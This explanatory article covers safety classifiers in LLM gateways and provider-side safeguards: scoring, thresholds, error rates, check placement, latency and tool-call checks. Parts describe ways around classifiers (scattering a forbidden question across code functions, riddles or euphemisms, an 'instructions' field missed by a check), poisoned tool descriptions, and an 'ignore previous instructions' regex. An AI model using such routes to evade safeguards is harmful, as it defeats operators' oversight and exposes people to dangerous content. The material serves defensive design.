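# Safety classifiers at the LLM gateway: where a policy is enforced and whether it carries across model providers

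## How a request passes through a gateway and what a safety classifier does

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and writes a continuation. Most organisations that use an LLM rent access from a provider, a company or service that runs a model and offers access to it. An LLM gateway is a server that receives requests from an organisation's applications and forwards them to one or more providers. Many gateways can also run safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a text breaks a policy, on both requests and responses. The operator is the organisation that builds the application and chooses the gateway, classifiers and providers.

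In 2026 the community behind Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on clusters of machines, set up a group to standardise AI gateways. Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) defines an AI gateway by its job, enforcing policy on AI traffic, rather than as a separate category of product. Policy here includes limits on how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) a client may use, rules on who may call which model, and guardrails, meaning any check that can block, change or record a request or response. A safety classifier is one kind of guardrail.

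### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a travel agency's website whether she can take her dog on the Lisbon flight. The agency's application sends the gateway a key and a short structured message containing the name of a model and the conversation so far. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes what happens next in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway.

The key is a virtual one, which the agency's administrators issued to this application. The providers' own keys stay on the gateway. The gateway looks up the virtual key, first in a cache and then in its database, and checks that it is valid and within its budget. It then checks the traffic against rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. The gateway rejects a request with a bad key. In a LiteLLM deployment that Intel describes in its software catalogue, the sender gets an HTTP 401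 error, the standard code for failed authentication.

A router then picks the destination. Administrators can group several deployments of a model under one name, and the router spreads the load among them. If a call fails, the gateway retries on another deployment in the same group, and if that fails too, it falls back to the next group on the operator's list. The fallback matters for safety because the next group may hold a different model from a different provider, and built-in safety features vary by provider. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a post for Cloudflare, a network company that sells a gateway, Liao attributes these differences to company policy, regional law, training methods and intended use.

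Providers also expect requests in different formats, so the gateway converts each request to the chosen provider's format and then converts the reply back. LiteLLM does this for more than 100 providers, and the application uses OpenAI's format throughout. The code samples in LiteLLM's *Getting Started* call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the same function, changing little more than the model's name and the credentials. LiteLLM also returns errors as OpenAI's error types.

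The provider runs the answering model, which writes the reply about the dog, and the gateway returns that reply to the application. LiteLLM then records the cost and writes its logs as background tasks, so the customer never waits for a database write. In the deployment that Intel describes, the gateway first looks for a stored response and, if there is one, returns it without calling a provider.

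LiteLLM recommends the gateway when several people or applications send requests, or when the operator wants virtual keys, spend tracking, central logs or guardrails. For a single Python application that needs none of those, it recommends using the software library directly.

A gateway can run a safety check on the request, the response, or both. In an example from Liao, a user addressed this prompt to an OpenAI model: "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected." Cloudflare's gateway first ran the text through Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that Cloudflare hosts on its own machines. The classifier marked the text unsafe under the category Non-Violent Crimes. The operator had set that category to "block", so the gateway rejected the request and returned a short notice that security settings had blocked the prompt. OpenAI never received the prompt, so the operator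 paid for no tokens there. If the prompt had passed, the gateway could have run the same classifier on the model's response before delivering it.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

Llama Guard is a useful example because its makers published so much about it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, an ordinary language model with seven billion parameters. They collected 13,997 prompts and responses, had an in-house team of testers label each as safe or unsafe and assign it a category of harm, and trained the model further on three quarters of them. The result is still a language model, but one trained to write a very short text of one particular kind.

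The classifier reads a prompt with a fixed format. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the one for Llama Guard 4, a later version of the classifier. The prompt begins with an instruction to look for unsafe content in either the user's or the assistant's messages, then gives a list of categories, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The classifier assesses only the last message. When that message is a response, the prompt must also include the user's request, since a reply such as "yes, about two hours" is unclear without it. The classifier answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

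The one-word answer hides a number. A language model produces its output token by token, and before each token it computes a raw value, a logit, for every token it could write next. The verdict is the first token, so the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" at that position show how close the call was. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the arithmetic. With *s* as the logit for "safe" and *u* as the logit for "unsafe", the score is

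p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the gateway treats any text whose score reaches the threshold as unsafe. If *s* is 2.0 and *u* is 1.5, the score comes to about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5 that text passes, and with a threshold of 0.3 the classifier flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more borderline violations and also flags more harmless text. Wang and Li's product has settings named low (0.3), medium (0.5) and high (0.7), and these are easy to misread: elsewhere in the same paper "high sensitivity" means acting on weaker signals, which calls for a *low* threshold.

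Other classifiers use different output formats. When Inan and colleagues made their comparisons, OpenAI's moderation service returned a probability for each category, and Microsoft's Azure service returned a whole-number severity score from 0 to 6. Inan and colleagues used the highest category probability as the overall score.

Some classifiers have no usable score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares a guard that outputs only a label with a reasoning guard, which writes out an argument before its verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores sat at zero or one, presumably because by the time such a model reaches its verdict the argument has already settled it. Moving a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 then changes almost nothing. With the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of harmless text,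 the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch violations. The label-only guard's scores tracked its real accuracy closely, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points. (The paper is also the launch of a fast guard, so its authors had a horse in this race.)

The software around a classifier can also discard its score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a common interface that converts the classifier's reply into a valid-or-invalid verdict and a list of category codes. An operator who receives only those cannot adjust a score threshold.

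### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of violations it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Llama Guard 4 provides realistic numbers for an example. NVIDIA hosts the model and reproduces Meta's in-house results, in which it has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for English responses. Suppose 1,000 requests pass through a gateway, the classifier checks the response to each, and 100 of the responses break the policy.

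| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response breaks the policy | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Response is harmless | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

Recall is 69 out of 100, and the false positive rate is 99 out of 900. Precision is 69 out of 168, or 41%, so more than half of the flags are mistakes even though the classifier passes 89% of harmless responses.

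One violation in ten responses is a high rate for a travel agency. If only 10 of the 1,000 responses break the policy, the same classifier catches about 7 of them and flags about 109 harmless ones. Precision falls to 6%, although recall and the false positive rate are unchanged. Precision depends on how common violations are in the operator's traffic, which a vendor's test set does not measure. F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall and appears in most vendors' tables, also depends on it.

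The false positive rate also varies with the traffic, since some harmless messages look more suspicious than others. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this on two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat. An operator who copies a threshold from someone else's documentation may therefore get two or three times as many false alarms as expected, and will only find out by measuring on their own traffic.

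### Policy, taxonomy and action

People often say "policy" for three different things, and much confusion about safety classifiers comes from that.

The safety policy is the operator's written rules on what users may ask, what the assistant may answer, what exceptions apply, and what should happen after each breach. The taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a classifier's makers trained it on. The action is what the gateway does when the classifier returns a match.

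Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists fourteen categories, from Violent Crimes to Code Interpreter Abuse. The travel agency forbids its assistant to promise refunds, which none of these categories covers. The agency also wants the assistant to tell customers which vaccinations a country requires, but a classifier could well flag that under Specialized Advice, which includes medical advice. In both cases, the classifier may work as its makers intended and still produce results that conflict with the agency's policy.

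Classifiers can use the same category name but apply different rules. Inan and colleagues distinguish the taxonomy of categories from the guidelines that define violations within each category, and those definitions can change between versions of one product. Under their 2023 guidelines, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive". Llama Guard 4's definition covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a supportive reply without links would violate the 2023 guidelines but not the newer definition.

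This also makes published scores hard to compare. In tests by Inan and colleagues, Llama Guard scored 0.945, on a scale where 1 is perfect, on their own prompts, which followed their own taxonomy. It scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of real user requests labeled using someone else's definition of toxicity, but still beat the two commercial services they tested alongside it.

The operator can narrow the gap somewhat by rewriting the category descriptions, which are part of Llama Guard's input and which Meta lets users edit. To prepare the model for such edits, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the list it was given. Policy-conditioned classifiers go further and take the operator's whole written policy as input with each text.

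The operator separately chooses what the gateway does when the classifier detects a violation. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists thirteen of Llama Guard 3's categories, and the operator can set each to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and responses. The travel agency might let through a customer's message about wanting to hurt herself but flag it for staff, and block any response that encourages her. The gateway in MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning projects, can also mask text. Its "sanitize" action redacts the offending part, such as an email address, and lets the rest continue, while "block" returns an error that names the guardrail and gives the reason.

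### Three places for a check

The operator's developers can call a classifier from their own application code, or the check can run at the gateway, as in Liao's example. The provider can also apply its native safeguards, meaning its own filters, classifiers and trained refusals. A single request may go through all three kinds of check. A gateway check can run before the call to the answering model, in parallel with it, or on the response afterwards.

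The people who build and buy these systems differ on several questions:

- Should an operator enforce its policy at the gateway, in each application, or through the provider's safeguards?
- Should the classifier be a hosted service, or should the operator run it on its own machines?
- What is the best way to keep one policy in force when the provider behind the gateway changes?
- Can a gateway check a response before the user sees it, when many applications stream the text piece by piece while the model is still writing?
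- If an operator gives a classifier a written policy, does the classifier apply that policy or fall back on the taxonomy from its training?
- When the classifier does not answer, should the gateway let the traffic through or stop it?

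## The case for enforcing policy at the gateway

The travel agency probably runs more than one application. Besides the chat on its website, it may have a tool that drafts replies to complaints and another that summarises hotel reviews, and different teams may have built these on different providers. If the agency decides that no customer's passport number may reach an outside company, an administrator can change one setting at the gateway, instead of three teams each changing their own program and someone checking that they did.

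Most of the people who make this case in public sell gateways. Liao argues that providers' built-in safety features differ, so a developer who uses several providers can't get uniform behaviour from them. Liao proposes a layer that treats every provider alike. The post doesn't measure how far providers differ, so readers have to rely on their own experience for the premise. Cloudflare was still making the same pitch in August 2026, when its *Guardrails* offered a "uniform moderation layer that works across models and providers".

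### One rulebook and one log

The argument is strongest for rules that apply to every application, whatever its purpose. Databricks, a data company that also sells a gateway, gives the example of a fictional firm whose chief information officer sets company-wide rules. Prompts must not contain customers' personal data, and every prompt must be screened for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). The gateway can apply both rules whichever team sent the prompt.

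A shared layer also keeps working when traffic moves to another provider. *From Regex to GPU* (2026), by Traefik, another gateway vendor, describes a setup that sends requests to OpenAI and resends them to Anthropic if OpenAI returns a rate-limit or server error. The operator's checks sit in front of both, so they apply whichever provider answers. An agency that relied on OpenAI's native safeguards would lose them when traffic switched, perhaps without noticing.

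LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* describes a way to manage rules in one place. An administrator defines a policy, here a named group of guardrails, and attaches it to all traffic or to particular teams, keys or models. Attaching policies to teams and keys requires LiteLLM's paid licence. Policies can inherit from each other, so the agency could mask personal data for everyone, add a compliance check for the finance team, and remove the masking for a test team that works with made-up customers. When several policies match a request, the broadest runs first, so a company-wide block takes effect before any rule for a single model. The gateway's response headers list the policies and guardrails that ran.

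Even in one place, the rules can be so numerous and interdependent that an administrator may struggle to predict which will apply to a given request. Policies can inherit guardrails, remove them, depend on the model, or apply only when no other policy matches. LiteLLM has a test page where the administrator enters a team, key or model and sees which guardrails would run.

The other argument for enforcing policy at the gateway is logging. Liao complains that developers who try out different models can't easily see what users ask and what the models answer, and a gateway records both in one format. Since August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, operators who put Cloudflare's gateway behind the company's login service also get the verified user's identity in their logs, so they don't have to trust a user name that the application passes along. A central log also stores whatever customers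 type into their prompts, but a setting Cloudflare added in March 2026 keeps token counts, cost and status and drops the text.

### Independence from the provider

Holders of this view also want a layer that doesn't depend on the provider's own choices, and here two qualifications matter.

A gateway can add refusals but can't remove the model's own. If the answering model declines to say which vaccinations a country requires, no gateway setting will make it answer. A response reaches the customer only if both the provider and the gateway let it through, so the gateway guarantees a minimum strictness across providers. Above that minimum, customers will still see differences, for instance when a fallback moves them from a permissive model to a cautious one. Liao promises a consistent experience "regardless of the model or provider you use", which is more than this minimum provides.

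TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, discloses in its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* that its built-in content moderation runs on OpenAI's moderation service, and that its checks for personal data and prompt injection run on Microsoft's Azure services. An operator who adopts these checks to avoid relying on OpenAI's choices about its models still relies on OpenAI's choices about moderation. But the moderation stays the same when the answering model changes, which is most of what the operator wanted.

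### What the classifier receives

A gateway lets operators run their own code at fixed points in the handling of a request, called hooks. With LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, the operator writes a single function. The gateway extracts the content from the request or response and passes it to the function, which can return it unchanged, return an edited version, or raise an error to block the call. The gateway then writes any edits back into the original message.

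The function can receive:

- the texts to check, which is all that most guardrails use
- images, either as data or as web addresses
- the definitions of any tools that the application offers the model, such as a function that looks up bookings
- the tool calls that the model has asked for
- the full list of messages with their roles, so that the check can tell the operator's standing instructions from the user's words
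- the name of the model that will answer

It also gets the identity of the user and team behind the key. Each item is present only if the call had one.

If a guardrail passes along only a list of texts without their roles, Llama Guard, for example, lacks the context it needs to judge a response.

According to LiteLLM, the function gets the same values whether the request is bound for OpenAI or Anthropic. The technical case for enforcing policy at the gateway rests on this, because a check written once then works for every provider. Programmers who want finer control can write separate hooks instead, but they must then cover each type of call (chat, image generation, audio transcription and several more), and any type they forget goes unchecked.

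### Before, during or after the call

LiteLLM's three main modes correspond to the pre-call, parallel and post-call check.

A pre-call check runs before the gateway sends the request to the provider. It can block the request, or mask part of it and send the rest. If a customer pastes her passport number into a question about visas, the check can replace the digits, and the provider answers the question without receiving them.

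With a parallel check, the gateway sends the request to the provider and the classifier at the same time. LiteLLM allows such a check to block but not to mask, because the original text may have left the gateway before any edit arrives. The check can still protect the user. LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* describes a check from the security company HiddenLayer in which the gateway holds the model's response until the classifier's result comes in. But this doesn't protect the data, because if the classifier takes 300 milliseconds to recognise a passport number, the provider has already received it by then. A parallel check is therefore unsuitable for the agency's passport rule, however fast it is.

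A post-call check can mask or block a response before the gateway returns it. On a streamed response, however, a custom post-call check in LiteLLM runs after the user has the text and can only record the breach. By the time any post-call check runs, the provider has already processed the request and charged for it. Lin, writing for the gateway vendor API7 in *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (2026), therefore argues that checking only responses is too late if an operator worries about what the provider learns.

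Operators can run some checks before the model call and others during it. TrueFoundry's gateway finishes the masking checks before it sends the masked prompt to the model. It then runs the blocking checks in the background while the model responds, and cancels the call if one of them finds a violation. TrueFoundry says operators don't pay for the cancelled response, though that presumably depends on how the provider bills calls cancelled partway through.

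### A blocked prompt in Cloudflare's logs

A pre-call check stopped the prompt about stealing company data before it reached OpenAI. The classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, reported category S2.

The block produced two log entries, one for the failed call and one for the call to Llama Guard. Liao explains that both carry the same event ID, so a reviewer can trace a customer's error to the verdict that caused it. OpenAI charged the operator nothing, but Cloudflare charges for running the classifier, even on harmless prompts. If the operator had set S2 to "flag", the gateway would have sent the prompt to OpenAI and added a note to the log.

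Liao's post promised more models and more kinds of check. Cloudflare was still using Llama Guard 3 8B in late August 2026, although Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. It had added a much smaller model, Prompt Guard 2, for prompt injection. The gateway splits long texts into pieces and checks each separately, which covers the whole text but could miss a violation that only shows when the pieces are read together. It supports eight languages, including Portuguese and Thai but not Dutch, so the agency has no assurance that the check works for its customers in Amsterdam.

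Liao also planned to let operators create their own categories, but the August 2026 list includes no custom ones, so it still doesn't cover the agency's ban on promising refunds. Cloudflare's layer applies Meta's taxonomy to every provider.

### What a check on the request costs in time

Cloudflare says its Llama Guard check typically adds about 500 milliseconds of delay per request, and more for longer texts. How much of that delay a customer notices depends on when the check runs.

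Call the classifier's time *D* and the time the answering model needs to reply *T*. With a pre-call check the customer waits *D* + *T*. With a parallel check, the gateway needs both results before it can reply, so she waits for whichever is slower, and the check adds

max(0, *D* − *T*)

which is the part of the classifier's time that outlasts the model's. The next table sets *D* at Cloudflare's 500 milliseconds and uses invented but ordinary reply times.

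| What the user waits for | Model's time | Total with pre-call check | Total with parallel check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer about the dog | 3,000 ms | 3,500 ms | 3,000 ms |
| The first words of a streamed answer | 400 ms | 900 ms | 500 ms |
| A one-word label for a complaint | 300 ms | 800 ms | 500 ms |

The parallel check adds no delay to the full answer, 100 milliseconds to the streamed answer, and 200 milliseconds to the label. According to TrueFoundry's documentation, the parallel check adds no wait before the first token when all goes well, but that holds only if the classifier finishes before the model starts to write. A 500-millisecond classifier does not finish in time when the model is fast.

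Running the classifier in parallel with the model wastes some model calls. If 10 requests in 1,000 break the policy and the classifier catches them all, a parallel check starts ten calls whose answers nobody will see. A pre-call check avoids those ten calls but delays the 990 harmless requests by half a second each. The parallel check is the better choice for an ordinary chat assistant, but the pre-call check is better when the policy restricts what the provider may receive.

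A post-call check on a complete response always adds its full time, because the classifier has nothing to read until the model has finished.

### Chains of checks

Operators usually run more than one check, and the order affects both speed and accuracy. The delays add up if checks run one after another, whereas the user waits only for the slowest check if they run in parallel.

Traefik recommends starting with what is cheap. Its example request goes first through regular expressions, which are patterns that match text by its form, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. These run inside the gateway in under a millisecond. Next comes Presidio, a Microsoft tool that uses statistical language processing to find personal data, at about 200 milliseconds. Only then do the safety classifiers run, all at once, on graphics processors. NVIDIA's three take at least 30 to 200 milliseconds each, and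 each needs its own processor with 24 gigabytes of memory or more. If any classifier blocks the request, the gateway cancels the others. The whole chain comes to roughly 400 milliseconds if the slowest classifier needs 200. (Traefik gives 180 to 350 milliseconds for NVIDIA's three in series, although the two minimums that it lists already add up to 230.)

The checks run in this order because a card number has a known format, and a large model on an expensive processor won't recognise it any better than a pattern does. Patterns are much worse at anything that depends on meaning. To stop prompt injection, one of Traefik's sample rules blocks any message in which "ignore" comes before "previous" and then "instructions". It would also block a customer's message that says, "Please ignore my previous instructions about the window seat." Traefik says its patterns give the same result every time,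 so the rule would wrongly block this message every time.

Masking should also come early because another company may run the classifier, and Lin warns that adding such a service adds another organisation that processes the data. If the gateway masks the passport number first, neither the classifier's host nor the provider receives it. In LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, the operator has to turn on a setting that passes the masked text from one step to the next.

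A plain LiteLLM policy runs all its guardrails together and blocks if any of them fails. The flow builder runs them in order, and the operator chooses whether a pass or a failure at each step leads to the next check, an allow, a block, or a custom message. One of its suggested patterns sends a prompt to a fast filter and allows it if it passes. Otherwise, the prompt goes to a stricter filter, whose result determines whether it is allowed or blocked.

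These two arrangements make opposite mistakes. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 break the policy. Suppose that the fast filter takes 20 milliseconds, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and that the strict one takes 500 milliseconds, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Violations caught, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of 990 | Average time |
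|---|---|---|---|
| Both run together, either can block | 9.8 | 117 | 500 ms |
| Strict filter sees only what the fast one flags | 7.2 | 2 | 74 ms |

In the second arrangement, the average time is low because the strict filter reads only about 108 of the 1,000 requests. Whatever the fast filter misses goes straight to the model. Adding a stricter second step in this way makes the policy more lenient, since the second filter can only clear requests that the first one flagged. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same texts, which narrows the gap between the two rows but doesn't close it.

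LiteLLM suggests using the same mechanism to retry a check that has timed out, by listing the same guardrail twice. But if the check "failed" because the classifier flagged the prompt, and the classifier's verdicts vary from run to run, the retry gives a forbidden prompt a second chance to get through. Operators who want retries would do better to use the optional policy setting that specifies a separate action for errors.

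Other gateways arrange their chains differently. MLflow's *Guardrails* describes checks in which a language model follows a written instruction, such as a description of toxic language, and must answer yes or no with a reason. The checks run in the order listed in a table, and when one blocks, the gateway skips the rest of that stage. The reason returned with a block can reveal what the check caught. In MLflow's own example, it repeats the email address that the guardrail had just caught. Lin advises that the message a user sees shouldn't reveal what the check matched.

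WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes two chains of checks. Every request passes through the operator's company-wide chain first, then through one specific to the chosen provider. The response passes through them in reverse, ending with the company-wide checks. This suits an agency that wants one policy everywhere and an extra rule for a provider it trusts less.

### Checks on tool calls

An agent is a model that acts by using tools. If a customer asks to move her flight, the agent may look up her booking, search for seats, change the reservation and send an email. The model writes out each call, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to models. Several gateways can also sit between the model and the tools.

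TrueFoundry checks every tool call before the tool runs and after it returns. If a check on the arguments fails, the tool never runs, which is how the gateway would stop an agent from deleting a database table. If a check on the result fails, the gateway keeps the result from the model. The tool has to wait for the first check instead of running in parallel with it, because a gateway can discard a model's response but can't undo a sent email. With a 100-millisecond check before and after each call, five tool calls add a second to the task.

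With LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*, the gateway can also scan tool descriptions earlier, when it fetches the list of tools. These descriptions tell the model what each tool does, and a hostile or compromised server can plant commands in them, such as one to reveal the operator's confidential instructions before using the tool. If LiteLLM finds a poisoned description, it leaves the tool off the list and refuses calls to it, even from software that already knows the tool's name.

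Deciding what should happen after a block is harder for an agent than for a chat. Traefik argues that an error code in the middle of a task can crash the task, because most agent software can't distinguish a forbidden step from a system failure. Its gateway can therefore return a normal reply containing a refusal, so that the agent may rephrase, skip the step or ask a human. By default, LiteLLM gives the model an error in place of the tool's result and lets it continue, though the operator can choose to fail the whole request. Letting the agent continue allows it to finish useful work, but also encourages it to try another wording to get past the block. An operator with an important rule may therefore prefer that the task fail.

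Tool traffic is also easy to leave out by accident. In LiteLLM, tool calls don't inherit the guardrails an application selected for the request, so the administrator has to switch the guardrail on by default. Lin describes a similar problem in API7's gateway, where a rule attached to a particular model doesn't cover tool calls because they aren't addressed to a model. Masking is also harder in tool calls. Fiddler's check for personal data and leaked passwords, which plugs into LiteLLM, redacts them in ordinary messages but always blocks when it finds them in a tool call's arguments, since it can't safely redact text inside structured data. The hooks around a tool also work only if the call goes through the gateway. If the agency's application runs the booking tool itself, the call reaches the gateway only as part of the model's response, and the result only when the application sends it back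 in the next request.

### Where the gateway's view ends

A gateway can enforce policy only on the content it inspects, and the documentation shows some surprising gaps. LiteLLM reports a test of its integration with Lakera, a security company's guardrail, in which flagged text reached the provider because it was in a field called "instructions" rather than in the ordinary messages. The integration's check on responses reads one common format and doesn't cover the native formats of OpenAI's newer interface or of Anthropic's. The claim that one function works for every provider may well be true of the general mechanism, but each guardrail built on it can still read some formats and miss others. Operators can find out which by sending test violations through every route. Cloudflare checks the text of a response, including the addresses of generated images, but not the images themselves.

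The gateway also has access only to the request and the response, so it can't inspect the model's internal state during generation or use the provider's data on abuse by other customers. If a native safeguard intervenes, the only sign at the gateway is a refusal or an error.

The gateway often doesn't have information about the user's purpose either. A diabetic and a smuggler could use the same words to ask which medicines a traveller can carry through customs without declaring them. LiteLLM passes the user and team to the classifier, and HiddenLayer's check can group related requests into a session, which helps a little. The agency's own application has access to far more information. Suppose the agency relaxes its rule and lets the assistant promise refunds on refundable fares. "You will get your money back" would then breach the rule only if the customer's fare is non-refundable, and the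 fare type is stored in the booking system, which the gateway doesn't check.

Lin concedes much of this on behalf of the gateway vendors. A gateway can't prove that a response is correct or that the application will use a safe response correctly, and Lin treats authorization, model evaluation and human review as separate controls. Lin also considers "make AI traffic safe" useless as a rule. A usable rule names the content, the traffic it covers, the action to take and an owner. It starts in a monitoring mode that records what the check would have blocked, and the check should begin blocking only after the operator has measured false positives and delay on its own traffic.

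## The case for enforcing policy at the provider or in the application

A gateway handles text on its way to or from a model. Safety researchers at model companies have reason to prefer enforcing policy at the provider, which runs the model, receives every customer's traffic and can apply a safeguard that no customer can switch off. The argument for enforcing it in the application is that the facts that matter are often outside the text: who is asking, what job they are doing and what the software will do with the answer.

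### Reading the model from inside

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting tricks that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample questions and answers for the rules, and the researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

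They trained two classifiers on the results, one for prompts and one for responses. The response classifier estimates after every token how likely the whole response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response once the estimate crosses a threshold.

The paper's best-known result comes from a different system than its figures for added refusals and compute. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten forbidden questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype prioritized robustness and refused substantially more often than later versions. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons questions, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals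 on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

(The attackers also exposed an ordinary software fault. For a while they could receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, so a good classifier was failing because of the code around it.)

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt classifier received only fragments. Or they could tell the model to answer in riddles, or to call the chemicals "food flavorings", so that the response seemed harmless without the prompt, which the response classifier didn't receive. Both methods also made the model perform worse. On a hard science test,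 Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind.

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt. Its second was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. An operator could build both at a gateway, for instance with Llama Guard and LiteLLM's flow builder.

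The third remedy needs access to the model itself. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations at the current token, *w* for the weights, *b* for a constant, and σ for the function 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

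Training the probe is harder than running it. Each label describes a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges usually open harmlessly. If two training examples share the same opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 0.5 on the opening, which is wrong for both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token by exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's raw score there. A token that scores 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't stop a response.

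In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system silently on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The table shows each stage's results, with the cost of the two-classifier design set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on live traffic |
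|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the model's compute. If the older classifiers added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new system would add under 1%, though the two setups aren't identical.

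The probe did not lower the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it. The jailbreak count is also weak evidence that the probe helped, because at the rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time. The probe's clear benefit was an eightfold cut in compute.

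There is better evidence that activations carry information the text doesn't. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe and a text classifier tended to miss different attacks, more so than two text classifiers did, and the pair together let through fewer attacks than either alone. The weighting was tuned on the same test data, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, cites work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes beat LLM classifiers against ciphers. That makes sense if the model can decode a message that a smaller classifier can't.

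All of these tests concern weapons of mass destruction. The travel agency would get a well-tested defence against nerve-agent recipes, but that defence would not help enforce its ban on promising refunds.

### Signals from a whole account

Forty questions about a toxin from the same account in a week look more suspicious than a single question, which may be idle curiosity. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will treat each question as the first.

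OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue for long enough, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI can also act on single users if the application sends a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. For a suspicious user, it may hold back the streamed response and release it only if extra checks pass. In a clear case it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

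The same request can therefore be treated differently depending on the account's history. OpenAI tells users that extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests depend on the request and the account's recent activity. Microsoft also monitors for abuse over time on Azure, where it resells OpenAI's models. When it confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access.

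An operator could write similar rules at a gateway and count its own users' requests there, but it couldn't learn from other customers' traffic. To find out how often its newest classifiers block legitimate security work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic sent to two earlier Claude models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how often the classifiers blocked them. A travel agency's logs would never contain enough of that traffic for such a test.

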